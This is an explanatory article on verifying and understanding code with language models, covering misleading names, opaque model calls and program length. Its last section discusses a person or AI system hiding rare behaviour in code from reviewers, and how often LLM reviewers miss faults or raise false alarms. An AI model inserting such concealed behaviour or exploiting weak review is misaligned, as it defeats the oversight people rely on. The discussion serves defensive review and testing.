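| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | −30.5% |

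Telling a model to ignore a program's comments doesn't always help much. In *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), false comments lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7% when it answered immediately, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. The instruction helped more when the model reasoned step by step, raising accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, compared with 92.1% without the false comments.

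A model may also understand the code and still write the wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct scrambled programs that contained false names. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, the model kept false names in the code, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes things apart, but described the operation correctly in a comment or in its text. Asking it to check each name didn't help in any of 12 runs, but asking it to write a new version from scratch greatly reduced the problem. The study covers only two programs, but it suggests that people should check the names when an agent recovers code from another form.

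The best remedy is to turn each name or comment into a test. If a comment says that a Pong program predicts the ball's position ten frames ahead, a computer can compare the prediction with the ball's actual position ten frames later. Readers can also replace all the names with placeholders, delete the comments and ask a model to explain the code again. If the explanation changes, part of the first one came from the names and comments rather than the code.

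Neither test can show whether a name accurately describes something outside the program. The variable `opened` in the shop's returns function could record something else, such as whether the box is damaged, and somebody would have to look at the parcels to find out.

### An unreadable part makes the decision

Suppose the shop uses this function:

```python
def accept_return(days, email):
    return days <= 30 and seems_honest(email)   # asks a language model
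```

As with the rude emails in Chain of Code, the function doesn't show how the language model reaches its judgement. Here that judgement decides every request made within 30 days.

This is a sensible way to use a language model when no explicit rule works. It misleads people only if they mistake the short program for the whole explanation. The name `seems_honest` encourages that mistake because it sounds like a description of what the model does. As Shen and colleagues point out, readers can't determine from a piece of code how a function defined elsewhere behaves, although its name may give a clue.

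One experiment tested how much models rely on the names of outside functions and variables by moving the original names away from the lines that used them. GPT-4o-mini matched code with descriptions correctly 75.5% of the time, compared with 79.3% in a control version with similar extra code. The other three models also did worse. Part of the models' apparent understanding of the code had come from the names of things they couldn't inspect.

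The shop can measure how much of its decision depends on the language model by replacing the model's answer. With *f*(*x*, yes) and *f*(*x*, no) for the decision on request *x* under each answer, the model's influence is

Pr[*f*(*x*, yes) ≠ *f*(*x*, no)].

If 90% of requests arrive within 30 days, the model's influence is 90%, because its answer makes no difference to the other 10%. Its influence would be much lower in a program where it settled only a few borderline cases, and the readable part of that program would explain most of the decisions.

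A table of fitted numbers can also hide the reasons for a decision. If a program multiplies each of 40 facts about a loan applicant by a weight and compares the total with 0.5, anyone can follow the arithmetic, but they can't tell from it why one weight is 0.31 and another is −0.07.

Wrong numbers are also easy to overlook. Guzmán Lorenzo replaced 2π with 6.283 in readable code, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept the rounded value, noting only that it was approximately 2π. Errors are harder to catch in numbers that have no correct value to look up, such as the weight given to an applicant's income.

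People can test such a table by changing one number at a time and counting how many decisions change. They can also refit the numbers on different data. If a weight then changes from positive to negative, its sign probably reflects the sample more than the applicants.

These tests show how much an unreadable part matters, but not how it works. An analyst could write a surrogate program for `seems_honest`, but that program would need its own agreement rate and tests. The shop's decisions could also change without anyone editing the program if the supplier updates the language model. The shop should record the model version along with each email and answer, so that people can at least find out which part produced a bad decision.

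### The program is too long to follow

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests judging the length of a proof relative to a library of concepts that readers share. The same applies to programs. A line that calls `median(prices)` is short and clear to anyone who knows what a median is, even if the code that calculates it fills a page.

Letovsky discusses several ways to shorten a program or proof:

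- replace familiar patterns with calls to the library;
- define a repeated pattern once and reuse it;
- search for an equivalent version in which such patterns are easier to recognise.

A coding agent can do all of this. Because both versions run, people can test whether they still behave the same way, or ask for a proof that they do.

A library helps only readers who know it. If an agent moves 900 of a program's 1,000 lines into 30 new functions, the main program will look much simpler, but a newcomer will still have the same amount to learn.

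Branching, as well as length, can make a program hard to follow. A program with *n* independent yes/no conditions can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of outcomes, so 20 conditions allow more than a million. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, models generally became less accurate as a program went through more decisions during a run. Feitelson notes that, for people, understanding a whole system is quite different from understanding a short extract, which is what most experiments use. Evidence that people can follow a ten-line policy is therefore only weak evidence that they can follow a formula with 128 terms. A language model's readability score is also weak evidence of how easily people can read a program.

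Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, argues that readability no longer matters much. People used to write, read and run software themselves, so it had to suit them. Now they can ask a language model to explain any program at whatever level they like.

Huntley demonstrates this with a deliberately cryptic function in Haskell, a programming language many people find difficult. A language model explains that the function puts the letters of a word in alphabetical order, and translates it into Python with simple names and comments, which makes it much easier to follow.

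The program also contains a variable with a misleading name, `moved`. One function goes through the letters once, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and is supposed to return whether anything moved. For "ab", which is already in order, it returns `True`. For "ba", it swaps the letters and returns `False`. The value of `moved` is therefore the opposite of what its name suggests. The sorting still works because another function stores the same value under the more accurate name `done`.

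The Python explanation is useful because a reader might never have understood the Haskell without it, but it is a second program that needs its own checks. These are easy because it runs. Testing it on "ab" exposes the wrong name, and a computer could compare the Haskell and Python versions on all 5,461 strings of up to six letters made from *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

Explanations on demand work best for questions about one part of a program, such as why it refused a particular parcel. They work less well for questions about everything the program might do, because the answer may leave something out. If people can't predict a program's outputs on new inputs, and no shorter equivalent exists, they can still test the program and prove things about it, but it doesn't explain much to them.

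### The writer hides behaviour from reviewers

A person or AI system writing a program may deliberately include behaviour that reviewers are unlikely to notice. If the behaviour is rare, ordinary tests offer weak protection because random inputs will probably miss it.

Reviewers can read the code instead, but most of the evidence on how well they do this concerns ordinary bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current language models reviewed pairs of circuit designs, one correct and one faulty. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

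False alarms matter more when real problems are rare. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains hidden behaviour, and a reviewer catches 96.5% of these but also rejects 2% of the harmless programs. Only about one in 22 rejected programs then contains hidden behaviour. If the reviewer rejects 59% of the harmless programs, the figure is about one in 600, and people would soon stop investigating the rejections.

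Deliberately hidden behaviour is probably harder to catch than an accidental bug, so the real detection rate may be lower. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), models most often approved wrong code because they missed wrong behaviour (37% of cases) or lacked information about the surrounding code (32%).

A second model can't reliably check the first reviewer's objections either. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) gave models review comments on code, some of which sounded plausible but were wrong. The models tended to accept the comments as correct, and the best one tested, GLM-5.3, recognised only 20.77% of the wrong ones.

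Proof is stronger where people can state what the program must not do. If the shop worries that its returns function secretly favours certain customers, it can require that the customer's name never affects the decision. For any parcel *p* and any two names *a* and *b*,

accept(*p*, *a*) = accept(*p*, *b*).

If a solver proves this, no special treatment based on the name can remain in the function, however rare or well hidden.

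Reviewers can also delete a line and run the tests again. If every test still passes, either the tests are incomplete or the line may be unnecessary, and the writer should have to justify it. Or they can have a different agent write a program from the same specification and investigate every input on which the two programs give different outputs. This works less well if both agents come from the same model, because they may have the same tendencies.

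All of these methods miss behaviour that the specification doesn't rule out and nobody thinks to test. They also don't examine the inside of a part that people can't read. If the returns function calls `seems_honest`, the language model behind it could favour certain customers because of something in their emails, and the function's code would look the same.
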